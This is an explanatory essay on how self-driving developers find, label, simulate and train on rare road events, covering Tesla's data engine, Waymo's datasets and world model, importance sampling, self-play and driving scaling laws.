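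Later work suggests that it depends on the task. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied artificial data built like a grammar, in which each symbol expands into smaller ones by fixed rules, and some rules are much rarer than others. In one task, a network had to name the symbol at the top, which required it to understand every part underneath. After a long initial phase, its error fell with the same exponent as Hutter's memorizer. In the other task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence, the theory gives a different answer: the layered structure of the data sets the overall exponent, and the rarity of the rules affects only the details. Predicting a cyclist's next move looks more like the second task. Reading a scene where one odd detail changes the right action looks more like the first.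 (The analogy is loose, as roads don't come with a grammar.)

A car that lacks the right group can still be safe if it detects that something is wrong and stops safely. Koopman recommended a version of this in 2018. He paired a complex learned "doer", which drives, with a simple conventional "checker", which triggers a safety response whenever the car leaves a region that engineers have specified as safe. Engineers can define that region cautiously, and the checker doesn't need a catalogue of strange objects. His ceiling therefore applies to fixing surprises one at a time, and he agrees that a car can be built to withstand surprises it has never encountered.

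### Where slowing down isn't enough

A car has to detect something unusual before it can respond, even with a rule as simple as slowing down for obstacles. Machine learning tends to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations, as Koopman warns, so the software may carry on as normal. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

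Making the system more sensitive to strange situations can cause many false alarms, because ordinary miles vastly outnumber strange ones. If a detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles and real surprises come once per 10,000, the car will brake needlessly ten times for every real surprise. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes cars braking suddenly for a shadow. Other drivers may not expect this. In California crash reports from 2014 to 2017, the most common type of collision was a conventional car running into the back of a self-driving one, according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*. Such collisions were twice as frequent as for conventional cars. The data are old, come from only five manufacturers and don't show how many of the cars had braked needlessly, but they suggest that a cautious car can still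 get hit.

Grouping also fails when two situations look alike but need different responses. The worker's hand-held stop sign looks like other stop signs, but a car that stops and then goes, as it would at any other, drives into the roadworks. A car that treats a patrol vehicle in a traffic break as ordinary slow traffic will try to pass it. A Waymo car tried to pass such vehicles on November 6, however its software classified them. Stopping is not always the right response either, for example on a railway crossing or in a live freeway lane.

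A stop that is safe for one car may not be safe for a fleet. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman assumes that a robotaxi can handle one dead traffic light and asks what happens when all the lights go out at once. If 98% of 1,000 cars handle the outage correctly, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time, and all of them may need help from the same remote staff.

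## How do companies find rare events in what their fleets record?

Most of what a self-driving fleet records is ordinary driving. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) reports that in about half of a random sample of Waymo's recorded scenes, the Waymo car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect it. The software learns much more from rare, critical moments than from scenes like these, so companies search their recordings for such moments, a practice called rare-event mining.

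### Tesla's data engine

Tesla explained its method in several public talks. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, called it a "data engine loop" that engineers spin "over and over", according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019). One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Engineers notice a failure. For instance, the network may miss stop signs that are partly hidden.
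2. They write a trigger, a small program that runs in customers' cars and flags moments resembling the failure. For hidden stop signs, Tesla trained a detector on the examples it already had and sent it to the fleet.
3. The cars upload what the trigger flags. The stop sign detector brought in tens of thousands of new images, as *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts.
4. People and large offline models label the uploads, marking what is in them and where.
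5. Engineers add the labeled examples to the training set and retrain the network.
6. The new network runs in shadow mode. It processes the camera images in customers' cars without controlling anything, and the cars record where its output differs from the driver's behavior or from some other check.
7. Engineers measure how often the network still fails, and the remaining failures start the next turn.

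According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, engineers also turn wrong predictions into permanent tests, so they should notice if a later version repeats an old mistake.

In June 2021, Karpathy described how Tesla had used this loop to stop relying on radar and judge distance and speed from cameras alone. The fleet ran 221 triggers. Some detected contradictions, such as a camera and the radar disagreeing about an object. Others detected situations that engineers expected to be difficult, such as driving out of a tunnel or following a car with something on its roof. Developing the triggers took four months, and the network went through seven rounds of shadow mode, as TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports. The resulting dataset had one million 10-second clips, with six billion labeled objects.

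A million such clips come to about 2,800 hours, or 83,000 miles at 30 miles an hour. A million cars that each drive 30 miles a day together cover that distance in four minutes. So the fleet's value lay mostly in which clips Tesla chose, not in how much driving it kept.

Speaking about perception, Karpathy said that with a large, clean and diverse dataset and a large network, "success is guaranteed". Tesla gave its first robotaxi rides four years later.

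Tesla's training set has probably grown enormously since then. Elluswamy has more recently claimed 1,000 lifetimes of driving, about 9,000 times the 2,800 hours of 2021, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Labeling every object in that much video would be a huge job. End-to-end systems need fewer such labels because the network can imitate the path recorded in each drive, but engineers still have to find the rare moments.

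### Three good clips a day

Suppose a company with a million cars, each driving 30 miles a day, wants clips of an event that happens once in 10 million miles. One car would take about 900 years to encounter it. The fleet drives 30 million miles a day, so it encounters the event three times a day on average, or about 1,100 times a year.

The trigger will also fire by mistake. At one false alarm per 1,000 miles, one car would send a useless clip only about once a month, but the fleet would send 30,000 of them a day along with the three good ones. One person checking a clip a minute would need 500 hours to review a day's uploads. Tesla's 2021 dataset took up 1.5 petabytes, according to NVIDIA, which made the chips Tesla trained on, so a clip averaged 1.5 gigabytes. At that size, the useless clips would fill 45 terabytes a day.

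The usual remedy is to filter in stages. A trigger has to be small enough to run in the car as it drives, while a filter in the data center can be a much larger model that examines the whole clip. Suppose each filter keeps 90% of the real events and 1% of the false alarms:

| Stage | Real events a day | False alarms a day | Clips to check per real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the cars upload | 3 | 30,000 | 10,001 |
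| After one filter | 2.7 | 300 | 112 |
| After two filters | 2.4 | 3 | 2.2 |

Each filter multiplies the ratio of real events to false alarms by 0.9/0.01, or 90. After one filter, one person could review the day's remaining clips in about five hours.

The second filter helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two networks trained on similar data may well mistake the same shadow for an animal, and then the second filter removes little. Filters can also discard real events without anyone noticing, because nobody looks at the clips they throw away. To measure how many real events a filter loses, engineers need real events that they found some other way. Checking a random sample of the discarded clips would hardly help, because almost none of them contain the event.

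The filters also can't recover anything the trigger missed. A stricter trigger reduces uploads, but if it catches only one of the three daily events, the fleet has effectively shrunk by two-thirds.

### Waymo's rare-scenario dataset

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo used hand-written rules and AI models to search 6,391,012 miles of recent driving for rare events. The automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the original distance.

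Nearly one in three of the candidates was good, compared with one in 10,000 in the made-up example. But Waymo's targets were much more common. They ranged from cyclists losing control to flooded roads, and together they made up about one mile in 3,000. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would be expected less than once in Waymo's 6.4 million miles, so no filter could be relied on to find an example.

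The team used this method to build a public dataset of 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long. Xu and colleagues put the total at about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds add up to about 22 hours. The team sorted the segments into 11 categories, such as construction, pedestrians, special vehicles and debris. Because Waymo's recordings already had automatic labels for objects and their movements, the rules could include specific criteria, such as a uniformed person directing traffic. For a category called Spotlight, the team used Google's Gemini model to search the database for particular unusual objects.

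Waymo searched driving it had already stored, while Tesla's triggers ran in the cars. Waymo can therefore search old recordings for a new kind of event. A new Tesla trigger finds only events that happen after the cars receive it, but it can draw on a far larger fleet.

The definition of a rare event varies widely between datasets. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenarios. To select them, the researchers ranked situations in an older public dataset by frequency and treated those beyond the most common 80% as the long tail. Driving at night and changing lanes both qualify under that rule. A system could therefore do well on many of these scenarios without ever having handled a much rarer event, such as a loose horse.

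### Labeling with hindsight

By 2021, Tesla had more training data than its human labelers could handle, Elluswamy said at a company event described in CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021). In response, Tesla used large offline models to do most of the labeling automatically.

An offline model can label a clip better than the car could at the time, partly because it can be bigger and slower, and partly because it can use later frames. For example, a car on a dark road might approach a faint shape that could be a bush. Three seconds later, the headlights show a man pushing a bicycle. The offline model can trace the shape back and label it as a man with a bicycle in the earliest frames. A network trained on those frames might then recognize such a shape three seconds sooner.

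Waymo's version works with laser measurements, which give the positions of thousands of points on the surfaces around the car. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that starts with a detector, which draws a box around each object in each frame. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object, and a simple classifier decides whether the object ever moved. For a parked car, the system combines the laser points from every frame, which show the car from several sides as the Waymo vehicle passes, and fits a single box. For a moving object, the system fits a new box for each moment using the frames before and after.

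Qi and colleagues scored the boxes by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. On vehicles, a detector limited to one frame scored 74.6 and the full system scored 84.5. The gap grew when the boxes had to fit more tightly, with the single-frame detector scoring 43.3 and the full system 57.8.

The researchers also asked three experienced people to relabel five of the sequences. The people scored 86.5 on average and the automated system 85.4. When the boxes had to match more closely, the people scored 60.5 and the system 56.9, mostly because the system misjudged heights. The comparison covered less than two minutes of driving, so it shows only that the two were close.

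A larger test measured how useful the automatic labels were for training. A detector small enough to run in real time scored 64.3 after training on human labels for a tenth of the sequences. Adding automatic labels for the other nine-tenths raised its score to 70.0, close to the 71.2 it reached with human labels for every sequence.

Automatic labeling saves less work on rare objects, where the savings would matter most. Qi and colleagues' system missed some pedestrians in unusual poses, such as sitting. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) found that a detector trained mainly on automatic labels matched one trained entirely on human labels on ordinary vehicles, but scored 43.6 against 60.2 on vehicles over 7 meters long. Seeing later frames helps an offline model label an object that is briefly dark or hidden,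 but it helps much less when the model has hardly ever encountered that kind of object.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

A trigger finds only what someone thought to look for. At Karpathy's 2021 talk, an audience member asked whether Tesla could write triggers automatically. According to TechTalks, he doubted it because a person has to realize that something like a tunnel exit will be difficult. He said general triggers would not correctly represent the network's actual errors.

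Jiang and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it can find rare objects without anyone specifying in advance what makes them unusual. A detector represents each object it finds as a list of numbers, and similar objects get similar lists. The researchers trained a second model to estimate how many other objects have lists similar to a given object's. If there are few, the object is rare.

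Companies distinguish rare objects from ones that are hard to detect. A car 80 meters away behind a hedge is hard to detect because only a few laser points hit it, and collecting more examples of such cars won't add any points. A flatbed trailer in plain view is rare, and training on more examples should help a detector recognize it. A common way to choose clips for labeling is to train several detectors and pick clips with objects on which their results differ, but this finds both rare and hard objects. Leaving out objects that are distant or have few laser points removes many of the hard ones.

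To compare methods, the team started from a set with a tenth of its scenes labeled and let each method choose 1,268 more objects for people to label, about 3% of the rest. Vehicles over 7 meters long served as a rough stand-in for rare objects:

| How the method chose objects | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement between detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, leaving out hard objects | 24.6% |
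| Few similar objects | 30.6% |
| Few similar objects, leaving out hard ones | 31.9% |

The detector's score on large vehicles rose by 31% when it was trained on the extra human labels and automatic labels for everything else. When people labeled twice as many objects, it scored as well as a detector trained entirely on human labels.

This is good evidence that a search for rarity can direct human effort well, but the test was small. Its public dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, a little over six hours of driving. Trucks are also not very unusual, and some of the "objects" rated rarest turned out to be labeling mistakes. The method scores only objects that the detector has found, so it can't flag anything the detector misses completely, as Koopman's early system missed some people in yellow clothing.

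Searching for rare objects also doesn't work for rare situations made up of ordinary ones. In a traffic break, every vehicle may be a familiar type, so the search would probably miss the scene.

### Training on the hardest tenth

Bronstein and colleagues searched for difficult situations instead of rare objects. Waymo regularly replays recorded drives in a simulator with experimental planning software in control, and some of these replays end in a collision or near miss. The team trained a model to predict these outcomes from top-down pictures of the recorded scene. They discarded most of the uneventful replays before training, leaving 80,000 of them alongside 5,600 that ended badly.

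The researchers then took 14,000 hours of newer driving, cut it into more than five million 10-second segments, and sorted them into ten equal groups by predicted difficulty. They trained a planner by imitation on different selections of segments and tested it in simulation on 20,000 randomly chosen segments.

| Training data | Segments with a collision | Segments with any failure | Progress compared with the recorded drive |
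|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| A tenth, with more hard segments as training went on | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

(Failures include leaving the road or the planned route as well as collisions.)

This planner performed as well when trained on a random tenth of the data as when trained on all of it. Gradually shifting training toward harder segments cut collisions by about 15% compared with training on everything, a difference of roughly twice its standard error. The paper also reports a 14% improvement in keeping to the route, but that difference is within the noise, and the paper's discussion describes the rates as comparable.

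In easy situations, the planner trained only on the hardest tenth of the data did no better than the one trained on a random tenth, and sometimes did worse, especially at staying on the road and on its route. Glassner and colleagues accepted a similar trade-off, but their method needs no separate model of difficulty because the training program picks out the largest errors in each batch. A wrong label can also cause a large error, so this kind of training may concentrate on mistakes in the data.

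These results come from a planner that was far from ready for the road. It collided in 1.46% of 10-second segments, or about once every 11 minutes. The benefit of selecting data may be larger or smaller once failures are thousands of times rarer.

Selection saves computing and storage, but it didn't save Waymo any driving here. The company had to record and sort all 14,000 hours to find the hardest 1,400 for training. Bronstein and colleagues suggest that Waymo could also use the difficulty scores to send cars to places where hard situations are common, which would reduce the driving needed.

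### What the recordings leave out

After retraining, engineers have to find out whether the failure has become rarer. A large fleet makes this faster. If the cars encounter a once-in-10-million-miles event three times a day, a month of shadow mode gives about 90 chances to compare the old network with the new one. But engineers can compare them only on events that the trigger catches. If the trigger and the network were trained on the same clips, they may miss the same unusual versions of the event, and the measured failure rate will be too low.

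Engineers also need something to compare the network's output with. In 2021, Tesla could use radar to check a camera network's estimates of distance and speed. No instrument can check a driving decision this way, so the natural comparison is with what the human driver did. But the driver may be rolling through a stop sign or braking because she nearly missed her turn. Even when she drives well, the software may have made a different choice that was just as good.

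Waymo's rare-scenario dataset offers some evidence that how closely a system agrees with the car's driver is an unreliable guide to how well it drives in rare situations. For each scene in part of the dataset, trained raters chose three possible paths and scored them from 0 to 10, taking off two points for a path that was unsafe, illegal or late and one for needless braking or dawdling. A system's path gets the score of whichever rated path it stays close to, with a minimum of 4. Xu and colleagues compared these scores with the usual measure, the distance from the path the car actually took, and found only a mild correlation across 19 submitted systems. One system had among the smallest distance errors but a lower rater score than most.

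Agreement with human drivers in ordinary traffic is also weak evidence that software will cope with danger. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving models on Waymo data and tried to decode from the networks' internal signals where the models predicted other vehicles would go. The models drove well in simulation overall, but in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared in those signals too late to be useful. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed random vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. A network like this could match human drivers for many miles in shadow mode and show its weakness only in the rare moments that the triggers are supposed to find.

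Shadow mode has another limit that better triggers can't remove. It is an open-loop test, which compares the software's choices with a recorded drive and never lets the software act. Suppose a driver waits to merge, and the software would have moved into the gap. The recording shows the car behind closing that gap, so the software's choice looks like a crash. But that car closed the gap because nobody was merging, and its driver might have made room. The raters who scored Waymo's dataset had the same problem, since they judged every path against how other road users responded to the original drive. The recording also has no camera images from places the software would have taken the car but the driver didn't.

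## Can simulated driving stand in for rare events on the road?

A simulator can at least suggest what would have happened if the software had moved into a gap that the human driver left alone. In this closed-loop test, the software acts, the simulated traffic moves, and the software has to deal with the result. Engineers can also repeat an event that happens once in 10 million miles as often as they like. The value of the test depends on where the simulated traffic and scenery come from.

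The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive with changes. Engineers might take a real left turn and move a cyclist over by a meter, or make the oncoming car faster. Everything they don't change stays realistic. But the other road users follow their recorded paths no matter what the driving software does, so a pedestrian may walk into a car that has already stopped for him.

To avoid this, engineers can simulate road users who react to the traffic around them, using a formula or a trained model to move each one. One common formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, accelerates a car towards its preferred speed and slows it as it nears the vehicle ahead, but real drivers behave in more varied ways.

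A learned world model is a network, trained largely on video, that generates the whole scene. It predicts what the car's sensors would pick up after each action the car takes. It can depict places and objects that no fleet has recorded, though they may not behave as they would in reality. Developers also combine methods, for instance by starting from a real recording and generating what follows.

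Waymo has simulated far more driving than it has done on roads. In October 2018 it reported seven billion simulated miles and 10 million on public roads (Billington, 2018, *Waymo completes 10 million miles of public road testing*). Waymo's post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 26, 2026) describes an automated critic that looks for bad driving in "the millions of road miles traveled each week (and tens of billions in simulation)". It is unclear whether the tens of billions are also weekly. Total mileage is a poor measure of how well simulation covers rare events, because ten thousand versions of one left turn add miles without adding a new kind of situation.

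### Making a rare crash common

Suppose a car crashes in one of every million simulated trips, and engineers want to measure that rate to within about 10%. They need to see roughly 100 crashes, because a random count typically varies by about its square root, and the square root of 100 is 10, or 10% of the count. That takes about 100 million trips. For an event with probability p and a relative error of ε, the number of trips needed is about (1 − p)/(pε²), so a crash ten times rarer takes about ten times as many.

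Importance sampling avoids this problem by making the event more common and then correcting for it. If the simulator produces a crash once in 100 trips, which is 10,000 times too often, each crash counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash. About 10,000 trips then produce 100 crashes. The weighted average per trip is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, which is the correct rate, and it takes a ten-thousandth as many trips as ordinary simulation.

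In this example, every crash has the same weight. In practice, a trip's weight is its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. This ratio is the product of one factor for each decision the simulator alters.

For example, suppose a driver brakes 10% of the time at some moment, and the simulator raises this to 20%. The simulator then multiplies the weight by 0.5 if the driver brakes and by 1.125 if she doesn't. If her braking has nothing to do with the crash, this change only adds noise, and the engineers need about 6% more trips for the same accuracy. These increases compound. A hundred such changes multiply the number of trips needed by about 430, and 300 multiply it by about 80 million, which is far more than the method saves. Eight nearby vehicles that each make ten decisions a second reach 300 decisions in less than four seconds. Liu and Feng say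 this growth is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

Another danger is that engineers make only some of the dangerous events more common. Suppose the software fails when cars cut in and also when cyclists swerve, but the simulator increases only the cut-ins. The engineers get plenty of crashes and an estimate of the crash rate that looks precise but leaves out nearly all the crashes with cyclists. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that, in a simple case with two separate regions of failure, a sampler aimed at only one of them gives an estimate that is too low, and that the error can't be detected from the spread of the results.

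### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan found a way to apply importance sampling to longer drives by training the surrounding traffic instead of the car under test. In their simulator, nearly all vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network has learned. Because the simulator alters so few decisions, the weights stay manageable.

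Training that network ran into the curse of rarity, since almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The team therefore cut from the training data every moment when a crash was not realistically possible within about the next second, and joined up the rest. In a preliminary experiment, a network controlled eight vehicles and earned a reward for each crash it caused. The cuts removed 99.3% of the time steps. With them, the network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

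The team then counted how many tests it took to estimate a car's crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in the trained traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 meters | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometers | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
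| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The real car was a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on empty tracks while a simulator fed virtual vehicles into its software.

On the short two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold. Unequal weights probably explain most of the difference. The team also ran 234 million ordinary tests on this highway, and the weighted crash rates agreed with those results. It could not check the larger reductions on the tracks this way, because running 25 million ordinary tests with a real car was not feasible.

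Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of tests in simulated ordinary traffic. So the method quickly calculates the crash rate in a model of traffic. If drivers in the model run red lights half as often as real drivers do, the estimate for those crashes will be about half what it should be, however many tests the engineers run. The study also varied only the roads and the behavior of other vehicles, and left out other factors such as the weather. It used those dangerous moments to measure a car's faults faster, and left training the car on them to later work.

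### A billion miles without human examples

Software can also learn to drive in simulation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving network through self-play, in which a learner practices against copies of itself. The network trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometers, about a billion miles, without any recorded human driving. The run took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost under $8,000, based on the reported rate of less than $5 per million kilometers.

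The simulated world was very plain. The team stretched and mirrored eight maps, which had 136 kilometers of road in total, to make 128 variants. Each copy of the world held up to 150 road users, all controlled by one small network. The network earned rewards when a road user reached its destination and penalties for things such as collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The size of these rewards varied between road users, so some drove cautiously and a few went against the traffic. The team also had up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason.

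Much of this driving was still uneventful, so the training program discarded the roughly 80% of samples in which the chosen action had turned out almost exactly as well as expected. This more than doubled the training speed and also produced better drivers.

The team tested the finished network on three public benchmarks without further training. CARLA is an artificial world with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax start from scenes recorded on real roads.

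| Benchmark | Self-play network | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

(All scores are out of 100. Waymax has no overall score, so the team made one from progress, collisions and leaving the road.)

I think these are impressive results for a network that had never seen a human drive. But the paper's description of the tests as driving among recorded human drivers is too generous. In both benchmarks built from real recordings, the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles, which followed recorded paths in Waymax and lane centers in nuPlan. These vehicles didn't react to the network as human drivers would.

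Flaws in the benchmarks caused most of the collisions. The network had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the network's fault. In most of the others, a vehicle controlled by a formula swerved into the car, or the scene began with a collision already under way. In four of the 15 nuPlan collisions, pedestrians kept walking along their recorded paths into the car. A simulator that produces this many false crashes is of little use for evaluating a driver that makes one real mistake in thousands of scenes.

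In a separate test, the self-play drivers averaged over 3 million kilometers between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash for American drivers. The software was held to a stricter standard, since any contact counted as an incident. But every vehicle in the test was controlled by a copy of the same network, set to drive safely, and the team had switched off the random disturbances used in training. Human drivers would also crash less if everyone around them drove carefully and in the same way they did.

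### From boxes to streets

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their work was entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. Their network received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers. According to *Pictura* (2026), few if any on-board sensors can supply such information. Later projects have begun to add perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains networks on images from the driver's viewpoint, and *Pictura* argues for drawing such images quickly by reducing a scene to boxes and lines. Images that simple leave out the shadows, rain and bright yellow clothing that have confused real perception systems.

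A system that trains by driving among copies of itself may also learn habits that fail around people. Two copies might settle on the rule that whoever creeps forward first goes first, which a human driver at the same junction may not know. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behavior as one of the main challenges in using self-play on real roads.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that with 100 training maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving examples cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% in tests where formulas controlled the other traffic. Adding more maps helped much more. Without human examples, the rate was 42.8% with 10 maps, 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.8% with 50,000. So, at least in that setup, simulated miles were a poor substitute for varied roads. Apple's network did well with far fewer maps, but the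 two studies differ in too many ways to say why.

Apple's result may also be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to work towards it using open software, with the eventual aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The researchers changed parts of the training, and their networks did not perform as well.

### Elephants and tornadoes

Waymo's world model provides some of what these plain simulators lack. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and had already been trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce laser measurements that match its camera images. Waymo (2026) announced the model in February and showed simulated encounters with a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

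Engineers can control the model by describing a scene in words, rearranging the road and its users, or sending the car along a different path from the one it took in a recording. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded scene fail when the new path strays too far from the original, because the cameras didn't record what was visible from there. A generative model fills in the missing views, but it invents them, so the simulation may leave out a child who was really hidden behind a parked van. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have picked up.

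Other companies work on similar systems. In 2023, the British developer Wayve presented GAIA-1, which generates driving video from earlier video, text and driving actions. In 2025, NVIDIA released Cosmos, a family of world models that developers of cars and robots can adapt with their own data.

Waymo's announcement consists of demonstrations. It doesn't compare software trained with the generated scenes to software trained without them, or report any effect on crashes or near misses on the road. Waymo says simulation prepares its cars for rare events before the cars encounter them. That is plausible, but a convincing picture of an elephant doesn't establish that the elephant moves correctly, or that practice with it improves driving on a real street.

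Measuring that benefit on the road would be slow. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and meets a certain hazard once every 10 million miles, or 26 times a year. If practice in simulation halves the failure rate from 20% to 10%, failures fall from about five a year to three, a difference that chance could easily produce. A quicker test would be to hold back real recordings of rare events and check whether the software handles them better after simulated practice, though replays have the faults already described.

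### What a simulator can't contain

The main objection to relying on simulation is that a simulator contains only what its makers or training data supply. Apple's simulated world has no police officers, for example, so a network trained there would not recognize that a patrol car was holding back traffic. It would probably try to overtake, as Waymo's car did in a real traffic break.

The usual reply is that known elements can combine into situations nobody planned. In Apple's simulator, the drivers learned without scripting to merge from several blocked lanes into one and to turn around when an accident closed the road. A simulator can also cover combinations far faster than a fleet. Two hundred everyday things can form 1.3 million combinations of three. Apple's simulator runs 42 years of driving an hour, so it could get through a minute of simulated practice with every one of them in less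 than four minutes.

Simulation works well when the hard part is predicting how things move. A network trained on many sizes, speeds and bad drivers has a fair chance of handling a new mixture of them. Simulation works less well when the hard part is interpreting what something means, because somebody still has to specify the right response. If the simulator scores a construction worker's hand-held stop sign as an ordinary one, more training makes the software repeat that mistake more reliably.

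World models trained on general video weaken the objection because their training data includes much that a driving fleet never recorded. They could perhaps produce a convincing traffic break on request. But unless an automated search finds the failures first, an engineer would have to think of requesting one, and Tesla's triggers have the same limit.

The generated scenes also don't show how often such events happen in ordinary traffic. Importance sampling needs that frequency, and nobody knows it for an event like a robotaxi meeting an elephant. Simulating the encounter can therefore expose a fault for engineers to fix, but a car's success in it can't be converted into a crash rate per mile.

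## Does driving improve predictably with more data and computing power?

Developers can rarely measure whether rare failures are becoming rarer, but they can measure how average error changes as they train on more recordings. Researchers summarize these measurements in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. Language model developers use them to plan training runs. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims that similar laws hold for predicting road users' movements and planning a car's path. The evidence comes from a study by Baniodeh and colleagues, which is also the source of the 447,000 hours in the comparison with teenagers.

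### Waymo's 84 networks

Waymo's safety drivers manually drove 5.6 million miles to produce the data, from which the team took 59.8 million 30-second segments. The segments add up to about 500,000 hours, the total in the abstract, but the paper gives 447,000 in its table and doesn't explain the difference.

In each training example, the network receives five seconds of a scene's history and predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users. It predicts in half-second steps, choosing each movement from a fixed list much as a language model chooses the next word. If it gave probability p to the movement that followed, the loss for that step is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when the network was confident in a different movement.

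The team assumed that the average loss L depends on the network's number of parameters N (its adjustable settings) and the number of training examples D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can be sure what a cyclist will do next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too few examples. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the network and dataset grow. Patel used the language model version of this formula to argue that larger networks alone can't close the gap with human learners.

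On a fixed computing budget, a larger network has to train on fewer examples. To find the best balance between network size and data, the team trained 84 networks, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, which the team estimated from the lowest point of a curve fitted to the results.

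The best model size grew as C^0.63, where C is computing power, and the best number of examples grew as C^0.44. Ten times the computing power therefore calls for about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. (These multiply to nearly 12 instead of 10, but the exponents are uncertain by 0.08 and 0.06.) The paper's statement that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the data refers to the ratio of the exponents.

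That ratio follows from the formula. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a 1% larger network trained on 1% fewer examples needs about the same compute. At the best compromise, this trade neither helps nor hurts, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. N then grows as D^(β/α), and the measured exponents put β/α at about 1.4. Because β is larger than α, doubling the data removes a larger share of the data term than doubling the network removes of the size term.

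### Small networks and a possible floor

For the same amount of computing power, the best driving network had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the driving network also trained on far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving networks need the extra examples to learn uncommon kinds of driving, because the recordings consist mostly of uneventful driving, such as going straight. They also suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does.

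The first suggestion is a version of the long tail argument, but the study didn't test it. Earlier work found that the best network sizes for different kinds of data, such as images and text, differ by a factor of ten to a hundred, with text needing the most parameters. The fiftyfold gap may therefore have little to do with rare situations. Either way, a small network is good for carmakers because it can respond quickly on an onboard computer.

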